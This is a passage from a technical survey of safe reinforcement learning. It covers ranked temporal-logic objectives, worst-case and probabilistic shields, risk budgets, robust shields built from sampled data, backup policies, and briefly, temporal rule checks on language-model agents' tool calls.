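With γ = 0.9, the slack would have to be at least 0.171R to permit the detour and less than 0.1R to keep the agent from bumping into a wall next to the goal. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than the usual values. A slack that permits the detour therefore also permits the bumping. Each bump loses so little value that the agent can repeat it forever and never reach the goal.

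A uniform slack also can't single out the detours worth taking. In a longer maze with four rows of penalty tiles, the agent should avoid the two rows with high penalties and walk through the two with low ones. But because of discounting, a two-step delay lowers the satisfaction value less when the goal is farther away, so any slack that permits a detour near the goal also permits every earlier one.

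### Ranking whole policies

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters to improve its overall score, so they can apply a limit to the policy as a whole. Skalse and colleagues start by improving the higher-priority objective. They then improve the second objective, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the higher-priority one within a small tolerance of the level already reached. To avoid training in separate stages, they run both processes at once, with faster updates for the higher-priority objective.

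The result depends on the underlying algorithm. The version based on A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, converges to a local optimum. If the agent gets stuck at a satisfaction probability of 0.90 when 0.99 is possible, it then protects the 0.90 level. The PPO version converges to a policy near the global optimum, but the proof assumes two-layer neural networks, and the remaining error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide.

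They compared their methods with three constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, training each method ten times in each environment. The first objective was a low expected cost instead of a temporal-logic formula.

- **Cart and pole with a safe region:** Most of the methods learned fairly safe policies. Among these, the action-filtering method earned the most reward, about as much as agents trained without a safety objective.
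- **Grid with unsafe squares:** The action-filtering method was the safest but earned no reward. One move in ten went in a random direction, so most routes carried some risk. Near-ties may therefore have been too rare for the reward to matter. The two policy-gradient methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the three competitors.
- **Busy road junction:** Every method had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often.

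Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, because the agents improved the second objective when the first was too hard. A designer who ranked safety first might disagree, because an agent that can't learn which actions are safer treats them all as equally safe and chooses among them by reward. Skalse and colleagues also state that their methods guarantee safety only for the final policy, not during learning.

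Tercan and Prabhu avoid multipliers. Their algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and computes the direction that improves it. If that direction would harm a more important objective, the algorithm tilts the direction until it no longer does. They prove that, as long as such a direction exists, small enough steps raise the current objective without lowering the more important ones. The proof assumes that the objectives are concave, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning.

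In the type of maze where action filtering fails, 4 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of test episodes. When avoiding penalties was ranked above speed, 7 of 10 did. The method can therefore solve problems that action filtering can't, but it isn't yet reliable even in small mazes.

### Formulas about unending behaviour

Policies often tie on satisfaction probability for formulas such as G F *depot*. If the robot can always get back to the depot, every policy that keeps returning satisfies the formula with probability 1, and these policies can then be ranked by task reward.

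*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) uses this to correct the behaviour of a patrol robot. The robot has to visit four corner rooms of an office repeatedly, but an electrical wire hangs across one corridor. It can avoid the wire by retracing its steps, or try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of being permanently disabled. If each completed round earns a reward, the robot tries to fix the wire because fixing it would shorten the rounds, just as a fixed reward for each accepting transition favoured the risky branch earlier.

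Hahn and colleagues instead rank the probability of satisfying the formula "complete rounds forever" above the discounted reward. The safe strategy satisfies it with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.8, so the safe strategy ranks higher even though the risky one has shorter rounds. With this ranking, Q-learning found a patrol that avoids the wire.

When satisfaction is ranked above reward, there may be no simple best policy. Suppose a robot must visit a depot infinitely often, and it earns 1 for each step of work but nothing during the two steps each trip takes. As in Křetínský and colleagues' example with two actions, the robot can bring its average reward as close to the maximum of 1 as desired by working long enough between trips. Kazemi and colleagues use a similar example to show that no policy with finite memory reaches the maximum. A policy that keeps increasing the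 time between trips does reach it, and still visits the depot infinitely often.

*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) points out that with discounted rewards, there may be no best policy. The robot can always gain a little by putting off its next trip. If the discount factor is 0.99 and it works without a break for the first 1,000 steps, it has already earned all but 0.005 of the maximum return of 100.

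Action filtering makes this worse because waiting one more step never lowers the probability of an eventual visit. The filter therefore always allows waiting, and a robot that follows the task reward may wait forever and violate the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues prevent this by making the robot choose at random, with a small probability υ, among the actions the filter allows. The robot then visits the depot eventually, and its return approaches the upper limit as υ approaches zero.

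Kazemi and colleagues use random inspections instead. The agent normally collects the task reward, but at each step an inspection begins with probability β. During an inspection, every step earns less than the worst ordinary reward until the agent takes an accepting transition. With β = 0.01, an inspection begins after about 100 steps of work on average, so a two-step trip to the depot takes about 2% of the robot's time. This turns the ranking into a single average-reward problem, although the designer must know the range of the task reward to set the penalty. The restrictions of their single-objective method still apply, so the formula can't include a safety rule such as G ¬*wet*.

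### Ranking safety above the rest of the formula

Bozkurt and colleagues rank three objectives. Their agent first maximises the probability of satisfying a safety formula, then the probability of satisfying the other LTL requirements, and finally the discounted task reward. It learns a value estimate for each objective and filters actions as described above.

The method was tested on a grid of 30 cells, where the robot moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. The task was to reach the right-hand side, stay there and keep visiting one cell. The safety formula forbade the robot from spending two steps in a row in a certain cell. The robot could cross either through that cell or between traps it couldn't escape.

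| Way across | Safety satisfied | Task satisfied | Both satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the restricted cell | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Between the traps | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the combined formula goes through the restricted cell and breaks the safety rule in 20% of runs. With safety ranked first, the robot goes between the traps. It then fails more often overall, in 36% of runs instead of 20%, but never by breaking the safety rule. Which policy is better depends on whether a safety violation is worse than a stranded robot, and a single formula can't express that preference.

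The learned policy took the safe route and, once on the right-hand side, earned a return of about 85 out of a possible 88. Training took about 131,000 episodes of 1,024 steps, or 134 million steps in total, for a product MDP of at most 270 states. Bozkurt and colleagues show one learned policy and do not compare their method with another.

The method needs no model of the environment, but its convergence theorem requires the tolerances, the formula rewards and υ to be small enough, and how small depends on the unknown environment. In the experiment, the tolerances ended at 0.05, which was small enough to separate 0.80 from 1.00. With the same tolerance, the railed and middle routes on the courier's floor would count as tied, and the courier would take the middle one for its higher reward.

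## What does a shield guarantee when the possible dynamics are known?

A shield checks every action before the agent takes it. If the designer knows everything the environment might do, a shield can prevent all violations of a safety formula from the first step of training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is. Constraints and rankings, by contrast, apply to a policy's average over many runs, so they can't rule out a violation in any particular run, and most give no protection during training.

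### From a formula to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training starts, in five steps:

1. Translate the formula into a safety automaton. This monitor reads the current label and the agent's action at each step, and enters an error state when the run violates the formula.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, which is a second automaton that accepts every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce. It may also accept impossible sequences, but it must not leave out a possible one.
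3. Combine the two automata into a game between two players. In each round, the environment player picks the next label and the system player replies with an action. The system player wins by keeping the safety automaton out of its error state forever. It also wins if the environment player does something that the abstraction rules out.
4. Compute the winning region, which is the set of game states from which the system player can win whatever the environment player does. Start with every state except the error states. Remove each state in which some label leaves the system player without an action that leads to a remaining state, and repeat until there is nothing more to remove.
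5. During the real run, allow only the actions that lead to a state in the winning region.

The fourth step lets the shield act in time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The first pass removes the states where the next move may take the car over the edge, the second removes the states one move earlier, and so on back to the last point where braking still works.

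The abstraction can be much simpler than the environment. In one experiment, a car's state consists of its exact position and heading, but the shield only needs to track which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall.

### A water tank with a slow valve

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent must learn which water levels use the least energy, but the shield needs no information about energy.

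The limits on the valve follow from the worst case the abstraction allows. The table applies to a shield that reads the level in whole litres.

| Valve and level | Worst case if the agent goes ahead | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, above 93 | Opening adds 6 litres in three seconds, so the tank overflows | Keeps the valve closed |
| Open, below 4 | Closing loses 3 litres in three seconds, so the tank runs dry | Keeps the valve open |
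| Closed, at 1 | One more second without inflow empties the tank | Opens the valve |
| Open, at 98 or above | One more second of inflow fills the tank | Closes the valve |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the limits of 93 and 4, and the same arithmetic gives the other two. Between these limits, the agent can use the valve freely if it keeps each setting for three seconds.

The game has 602 states, and the system player can win from most of them. The shield may block an action that would not have caused a violation. For example, if the agent closed the valve at level 3 and little water flowed out, the tank would not run dry. The shield still blocks the action because the abstraction also allows the full outflow.

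### Correctness and minimal interference

A shield is correct if every run under it satisfies the formula and it always leaves the agent at least one action. The run starts in the winning region. Whatever label comes next, at least one action leads to a state in the region, because the fourth step would otherwise have removed the current state. The shield allows only such actions, so the run never reaches the error state. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it covers an untrained agent that acts at random as well as a trained one.

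The proof requires the starting state to be in the winning region. If it isn't, no shield can enforce the formula under that abstraction.

Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. A blocked action leads outside the winning region, where the environment player can force an error within finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and the run so far, and gives every outcome the abstraction allows a positive probability. In this MDP, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment could be this MDP, so a correct shield has to block the action.

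Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, the agent could safely close the valve at level 3, but the shield still blocks that action. The shield also treats a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation the same as a one-in-two chance.

The courier has no route free of failures. If the abstraction includes the events that cause them, the environment player can always trigger a failure, and no shield exists. If the designer leaves these events out, a shield exists, but its guarantee doesn't cover runs in which they happen. Shields that tolerate a small risk avoid this dilemma by giving a weaker guarantee.

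### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it lists the safe actions and post-posed if it corrects the agent's choice. With a preemptive shield, the learner in effect faces an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a 2022 survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, calls them pre-shields and post-shields.

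A post-posed shield can protect an already trained policy without changing it. However, if the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, the replacement may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and chooses another action only if every ranked one is unsafe.

Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with either type of shield, under two conditions:

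- The agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, the shield allows the agent to close the valve at level 50 if it has been open for three seconds, but not if it has been open for one. An agent that observes only the level would see the same choice lead to different results for no apparent reason.
- A post-posed shield must choose its replacements with fixed probabilities. Otherwise, the environment would seem to change during training.

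The agent does not need the shield's state if the rule concerns only the present (for example, "never touch a wall") and the environment's current label determines the abstraction's state.

### Why the shield has to stay on after training

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent learns what reward the replacement earned. It must then decide what to record for the action it originally proposed. Suppose the valve is closed at level 95 and the agent proposes to open it. The shield keeps it closed, and the agent earns a reward of 2 for low energy use. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to credit the proposal:

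- The agent records a penalty for "open", such as −10. It can then learn that opening the valve is a bad choice at this level without ever flooding the tank.
- The agent records the reward of 2 for "open" as well as for "closed". The two choices now look equally good, because the shield turns them into the same action.

With the second method, the final policy may still propose opening the valve at level 95. This is harmless while the shield is on, but without it the tank may overflow. A penalty makes such proposals less likely but doesn't rule them out. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on with or without the penalty.

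A preemptive shield creates a similar problem. The agent never tries the blocked actions, so it never learns that they are bad.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents come to depend on a shield. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake must not run into its own body or the other snake. The opponent's moves are uncertain, so their shield blocks moves based on their estimated risk. They trained four agents with a reward that encouraged risky attacks, then tested each agent in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

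| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for each blocked move | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent that had trained without a shield did best, because it had experienced collisions and learned to avoid them. Penalizing the other agents for blocked moves reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for a move that could lead to a collision later may be harder to learn from than the collision itself.

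Training without a shield does little harm in a computer game, but a physical robot trained that way would have to learn from real collisions. Its designer will usually prefer to train it with a shield, and then has to keep the shield working for as long as the robot is in use.

### Effects on learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five tasks. None of the shielded agents violated its safety formula.

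| Task | Safety rules | Effect of the shield on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Visit regions in order on a 9-by-9 grid | Don't hit walls, and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | Faster |
| Visit two regions in order on a 15-by-9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | Best route found only with a shield and a ranking of three actions |
| Drive clockwise around a block | Don't hit walls | Faster |
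| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any divers | No change |
| Water tank | Keep the level and valve within their limits | Best policy found sooner |

Computing the shield took at most two seconds in the four tasks with reported times. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but took much less time with one.

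Several things could explain the faster learning. A shielded agent starts with information about the environment that an unshielded one must discover, and it doesn't lose reward through violations. In the grid worlds, it also learned more from each corrected step, because it updated its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the one it carried out. If the shield rejected all three actions in a ranking and substituted another, a single step could update four estimates. The experiments don't separate these effects.

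A large penalty for unsafe actions did not replace a shield. On the 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded agent with this penalty learned no faster and never reached the highest reward. Penalties could also hinder a shielded agent. On the larger grid, the agent found the best route only when it submitted three actions and received no penalty for the shield's corrections.

The Seaquest result shows that a shield can enforce its rules without making the agent better at the task. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield also needed the oxygen level, depth and number of divers, which it read directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors for these values, and a shield can only enforce a formula on the labels it receives. In the tank example, if the level sensor were stuck at 50 litres, the shield would let the agent overflow the tank.

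### What happens if the abstraction is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it requires an abstraction. They argue that this requirement is unavoidable because an agent that must never take an unsafe action needs to know in advance which actions are unsafe.

If the abstraction allows too many outcomes, the shield blocks too much, and there may be no winning region at all. Leaving out a possible outcome is more dangerous, because if that outcome occurs, the game moves to a state in which the system player has already won. Every action counts as winning there, so the shield stops blocking anything. Suppose the abstraction allows the water level in a tank to rise by at most 2 litres per second, but a faulty valve lets in 5 litres in one second. From then on, the shield would let the agent leave the valve open until the tank overflowed. The construction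 doesn't provide a fallback, so an engineer should treat this state as an alarm and add one, such as closing the valve.

Shields are also harder to compute for large environments. The game can have as many states as the number in the safety automaton multiplied by the number in the abstraction. According to Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that no algorithm can compute the least restrictive shield for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete changes. Researchers therefore assume simpler dynamics or accept shields that also block some safe actions.

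### Shields for "eventually" formulas

A classic shield enforces only safety formulas, but these include rules with deadlines. In one example from the survey, a second signal must rise within five steps of the first. The courier's deadline is another such rule, so in an environment where failures can always be avoided, a shield could block any detour that left too little time to reach the depot.

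Without a deadline, F *depot* is not a safety formula. A shield that blocks only losing actions lets the robot wait forever, as action filtering with a ranking did.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, extend shields to all ω-regular formulas, including LTL. Their shields are based on a strategy template, which divides the requirements of the formula into local rules for actions:

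- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- The agent must eventually stop taking a co-live action. For F G *depot*, leaving the depot is an action of this kind.
- If the agent keeps returning to states where it can take an action from a live group, it must keep taking actions from that group. For G F *depot*, turning towards the depot belongs to such a group.

The algorithm computes the template from a graph of the possible transitions, without their probabilities. If it assumes an opponent picks the outcome of each action, every run under the shield satisfies the formula. If it assumes the outcomes are random, the formula holds with probability 1. Each guarantee requires the run to start in a state from which the agent can achieve it.

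The shield acts on a trained policy that chooses its actions at random. It sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and lowers the probability of a co-live action each time the agent takes it. For a live group, it counts the agent's visits to the relevant states since it last took an action from the group. It then adds this count, multiplied by an enforcement parameter γ, to the probability of each action in the group, and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. (This γ is not the discount factor.)

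Suppose a patrol robot at a junction chooses to work with probability 0.9 and to turn towards the depot with probability 0.1. After k visits without a turn, the shield raises the probability of turning to (0.1 + γk)/(1 + γk).

| Visits since the last turn | Probability of turning, γ = 0.01 | Probability of turning, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
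| 20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

A threshold θ removes any action whose probability has become too small. With θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, after 170 visits the shield removes the option to work, so the robot has to turn. With γ = 0.01, this takes 1,700 visits. An operator can change γ while the robot is running, for example to send it to a charging station more urgently when its battery is low.

Lowering γ and θ makes the shielded policy behave more like the original policy over any fixed number of steps. Anand and colleagues prove that the loss of discounted reward can be made as small as desired if the agent can satisfy the formula from every state. They prove the same for long-run average reward with formulas such as G F *depot*, if the agent can also reach every state from every other.

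They acknowledge that in such an environment, a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability already satisfies the formula with probability 1. But that policy may visit the depot extremely rarely, so the practical benefit of the shield is more frequent visits.

Anand and colleagues tested their shield on 383 randomly generated grids, using a robot trained for average reward without regard to the formula. For about the same reward, the shielded robot visited the required region much more often than an unshielded robot with some randomness added to its policy. Raising γ increased the number of visits but lowered the reward, especially when the region was far from the rewarding cells. They couldn't compare their method with the most similar earlier shields because they had no access to those tools.

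### Temporal rules for tool calls

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses strategy templates to shield language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a flight-booking service. A language model translates a company's manual into temporal formulas, such as a rule that the agent must check the distance before booking a trip. MENTOR turns these formulas into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment player chooses their results. It blocks unsafe calls, suggests permitted ones, and prevents the agent from ending a task with unfinished duties until the agent reaches a call limit. On airline tasks, the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, Haiku improved only from 23% to 26%. MENTOR can't guarantee compliance with the manual,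 because language models write the formulas and label free-text results, and can make mistakes in both. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic solver to enforce safety rules only, checking each call before the agent makes it. In simulated retail and airline services, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Such a check should achieve full compliance by design, so it is more informative that the agents also completed more tasks within the rules, rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

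## What can a shield guarantee when failure is a matter of probability?

Since every route on the courier's floor can fail, a worst-case shield would block all three. If the designer accepts a satisfaction probability of 0.95, a more tolerant shield can block only the open route, and the courier then learns to take the middle one for its task reward of 5. A shield that checks the probabilities with which the courier picks each route, instead of the route it has picked, also permits the random draw, which has a reward of 6.67.

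The courier makes only one decision, so limiting the risk of that decision limits the risk of the whole run. Most agents make many decisions, and the risks add up. The shields in this section all deal with safety formulas, including those with deadlines, and differ mainly in how they track the total risk.

### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the whole run

Suppose a robot passes three junctions on its way to the depot. At each one, it can take a shortcut that floods 5% of the time or a longer path that is always dry. A simple shield allows an action if the robot can still satisfy the formula with probability at least 0.95 by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Each shortcut passes this test because the robot could take the dry path at every later junction. But a robot that takes all three shortcuts satisfies the formula with probability 0.95³, about 0.857. The shield does not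 account for the risk the robot has already taken, a limitation shared by the action filters used for ranked objectives.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) find this weakness in the δ-shield, a common shield for probabilistic safety. It compares each action's risk with the lowest risk attainable in the same state, and allows the action if δ times its risk is no higher than that minimum. The lowest risk on the courier's floor is 0.01, so a shield with δ = 0.2 allows risks up to 0.05 and blocks only the open route. At the three junctions, the lowest risk is zero, so the shield blocks every shortcut for any positive δ. An additive version instead allows risks up to a fixed amount above the minimum. If that amount is 0.05, the robot can take all three shortcuts.

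The designer therefore has to tune δ, which has no fixed relation to the risk of the whole run. Heck and colleagues prove that no value of δ strictly between 0 and 1 is reliable in every MDP.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

With a probability threshold, a shield is correct if every policy under it meets the threshold, and minimally interfering if it never changes a policy that would meet the threshold without it. Heck and colleagues prove that if the allowed failure probability is strictly between 0 and 1, some MDPs have no shield with both properties.

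The proof uses an example with only five states. A robot is equally likely to end up in the left or the right corridor. In either corridor, it can walk, which keeps it dry, or dash, which always puts it in water. The allowed failure probability is 0.5.

- A robot that dashes only in the left corridor fails half the time, which is acceptable. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow dashing on the left.
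- The same argument applies to a robot that dashes only in the right corridor, so the shield must allow dashing there too.
- A shield that allows both lets a robot dash in either corridor, and this robot always fails.

A policy's failure probability depends on every run the policy could produce, but the shield observes only one of them. For example, when a robot is in the left corridor, its history does not include what it would have done in the right one.

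Heck and colleagues then design shields that keep one property and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk of each choice along the current run and allows the next choice as long as

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)) ≤ ν − V(s₀)

Here ν is the allowed failure probability and V(s) is the lowest failure probability attainable from state s. Q(s, d) is the failure probability if the robot chooses d in s and then acts as safely as possible. Pr(hₖ) is the probability of reaching step k by the same path. When the total would exceed the limit, the shield permits only the safest actions.

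This works at the three junctions. With ν = 0.05, the first shortcut uses up the whole limit, so the shield blocks the second. It fails in the corridors, where dashing on the left and dashing on the right each add 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would have taken the greatest possible risks everywhere else. It permits a risky choice only after the robot has acted safely enough to offset those assumed risks. Saturated shields lie between the two. They are safe, but permitting any additional policy would make them unsafe.

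| Shield | Dash on the left | Dash on the right | Worst failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Saturated (one of many) | Allowed | Blocked | 0.5 |

Another saturated shield allows dashing on the right instead, and others let the robot dash in both corridors but limit how often it may do so in each. Someone has to choose among them, because the threshold alone doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

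The paper's conclusion lists the optimistic shield among those that guarantee safety, but its theorem proves only that the choices observed in any single run are consistent with some safe policy. As the corridors show, the policy that produced those choices may still fail every time.

### Adding permissions one at a time

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. Their method then goes through a log of situations and the choices an agent made in them, and permits each choice if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold. The order of the log matters because choices permitted early can leave too little allowable risk for more useful ones later.

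The online version doesn't need an existing log. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next episode on. Every episode, including the first, therefore has a safe shield, as long as the designer knows the transition probabilities.

The shield must not be updated until the episode ends. Suppose the shield in the corridor example could change during an episode. If the robot tried to dash on the left, the shield would permit it, because one dash keeps the risk within the limit. If the coin had come up the other way, the shield would have permitted a dash on the right for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe, but a robot that dashes in both corridors would still always fail.

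The experiments used three grid worlds and a power-management task in which a device must serve requests without draining its battery. The table shows the results for an agent trained for reward alone, with an allowed failure probability of 0.2. Each shield's column lists the failure probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task | Failure without a shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
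|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0.000 / 2% | 0.125 / 74% | 0.125 / 94% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.000 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.062 / 87% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0.000 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.912 | 0.000 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% |

The additive δ-shield had no effect in two tasks where the agent was too risky. In the larger drone task, it met the threshold and allowed more choices than the online shield, but the designer could not have relied on this in advance.

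The online shield met the threshold in all four tasks, but it blocked choices that did no harm. In the corridor, the agent was already safe enough without a shield, yet the online shield blocked 6% of its choices. A more cautious drone agent failed only 1.4% of the time on its own, when 20% was allowed, and the online shield still blocked about a fifth of its choices. The pessimistic shield did little better than the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

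These figures measure how much the shields interfere, not how much reward the agents lose, since blocking a choice may reduce an agent's reward a lot or not at all. The shields also needed the history of the run so far to be permissive. In the smaller drone task, a version that used only the current state allowed 24% of choices, compared with 66% for a shield built from a log of full histories.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

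Another solution to the corridor problem is to have the agent declare in advance how it will divide the risk. ProbShield, a shield for known MDPs, works this way, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends it.

The agent starts each run with a violation budget equal to the allowed failure probability. Along with each action, it assigns a budget to every product state that might come next, under two rules:

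- The budget of a state must be at least the lowest probability of violation attainable from it.
- The average of the assigned budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current budget.

Once the formula is violated, the lowest attainable probability of violation is 1, so the budget must also be 1. Since the budget can't rise on average, a run that starts with a budget of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ending in violation.

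Suppose the allowed failure probability in the three-junction example is 0.10. If the robot takes the first shortcut, the failure budget b for the case where it stays dry must satisfy 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × b ≤ 0.10.

| Point in the run | Budget |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.1000 |
| Dry after one shortcut | 0.0526 |
| Dry after two shortcuts | 0.0028 |

The robot can take the third shortcut with a probability of at most about 0.055. At that limit, the failure probability for the whole run is exactly 0.10.

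In the corridor example, the robot has to assign budgets before it knows which corridor it will enter. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but it can't assign 1 to both. A policy is safe exactly when it corresponds to an allowed assignment.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. This shield also receives a declaration from the agent about the other branches. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the transition probabilities and the lowest attainable risks are known exactly, the shield admits only safe policies and the best safe policy's reward remains attainable. However, the action space is larger because the agent must also learn how to divide its budget.

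### Estimating the probabilities from samples

If the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities and estimates them from data, a shield that treats the estimates as exact can mistake a risky action for a safe one. For example, a shortcut that floods 5% of the time has a 36% chance of staying dry in all of 20 trials, in which case the shield would treat it as safe.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. The shield applies the second budget rule to the worst probabilities within these intervals. The confidence has to cover all the intervals at once, so each has to be wider than it would be on its own. For a model with 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, an outcome that never occurs in the samples has the following upper bound:

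| Samples of the action | Highest probability the shield must assume |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

With 100 samples and an allowed failure probability of 0.05, the robot could not be sure of staying within its budget even on a path that never floods. It would need about 207 samples of that path's crucial step.

Sampling alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so the method also needs the designer to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the designer knows the minimum, the learner can rule out unseen outcomes once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus that minimum.

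The guarantee covers every policy from the first shielded episode, whether or not the agent is still learning, but only if all the intervals contain the true values. The 95% is the confidence that they all do. In the other 5% of cases, at least one interval misses its true value, and the shield may allow too much risk in every episode that follows.

Someone also has to collect the data before the shield can protect the agent. In the experiments, a simulator provided between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A physical robot could not safely collect such samples, although logs from earlier operation might supply some.

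The simulator only has to model what matters for safety. In a Pacman game with 28 free cells, the coins can form up to 2²⁸ different patterns, but the shield needs only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which have 4,624 combinations. Another task used a grid with bombs and medical stations. After stepping on a bomb, the agent had to reach a medical station within 10 steps and stay there for one more step, and it had to satisfy this rule with probability 0.99.

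The robust shields met the required safety thresholds in all reported tests. With few samples, the agents were overly cautious and earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build any shield. With more samples, their rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when the sample size was small or moderate.

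Each test used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs. An agent with a true satisfaction probability of 0.95 would pass all 15 episodes 46% of the time, so these tests are weak evidence of whether an agent meets a threshold of 0.99. The evidence for that comes from the proof. The tests are more informative about the point-estimate shields, whose failures were large enough to show up in a small sample.

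An agent can also keep its satisfaction probability above a threshold by limiting how often it experiments. Suppose it has a fixed policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.99 and a learning policy that might fail every time. If it uses the learning policy in at most 4% of episodes, chosen at random, its overall satisfaction probability stays above 0.95. The adaptive policy-switching method of 2024 is also designed to meet its threshold from the first episode. As with the courier's random draw, such a threshold holds only on average, so episodes with experimentation may be much riskier.

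### Handing over to a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler interface, in which the agent doesn't have to divide a budget among future states. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of violating the formula. At each step t, the shield calculates the risk of a violation if the agent takes the task policy's action once and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this risk is below a step budget εₜ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The method handles regular safety properties, whose violations a finite monitor can detect. These include all LTL safety formulas.

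The step budgets must add up to no more than the allowed failure probability ε. The simplest choice for a run of T steps is to give each step ε/T. With three junctions and ε = 0.10, each junction gets 0.033, so the shield blocks every shortcut, although the robot could take two and stay within ε. For endless runs, the budgets can shrink over time. One suitable series gives the first step about 61% of the total, which would allow the first shortcut but not the second.

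Goodall and Belardinelli claim that these budgets keep the whole run within ε if the backup policy alone would do so from the start, but their proof misses a case. Suppose ε is 0.05, divided equally between two steps. Every action at the first step carries a 4% risk, so the shield switches to the backup policy, which must take that risk too. At the second step, the task policy proposes an action with a 2% risk, which the shield allows because it is below the step budget of 0.025. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.059, which exceeds ε.

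The proof includes the risks that the shield permits but omits those that the backup policy can't avoid. A designer can correct this by subtracting the backup policy's own risk from ε before dividing up the rest. If the backup policy has no risk at the start, the claim holds without this correction.

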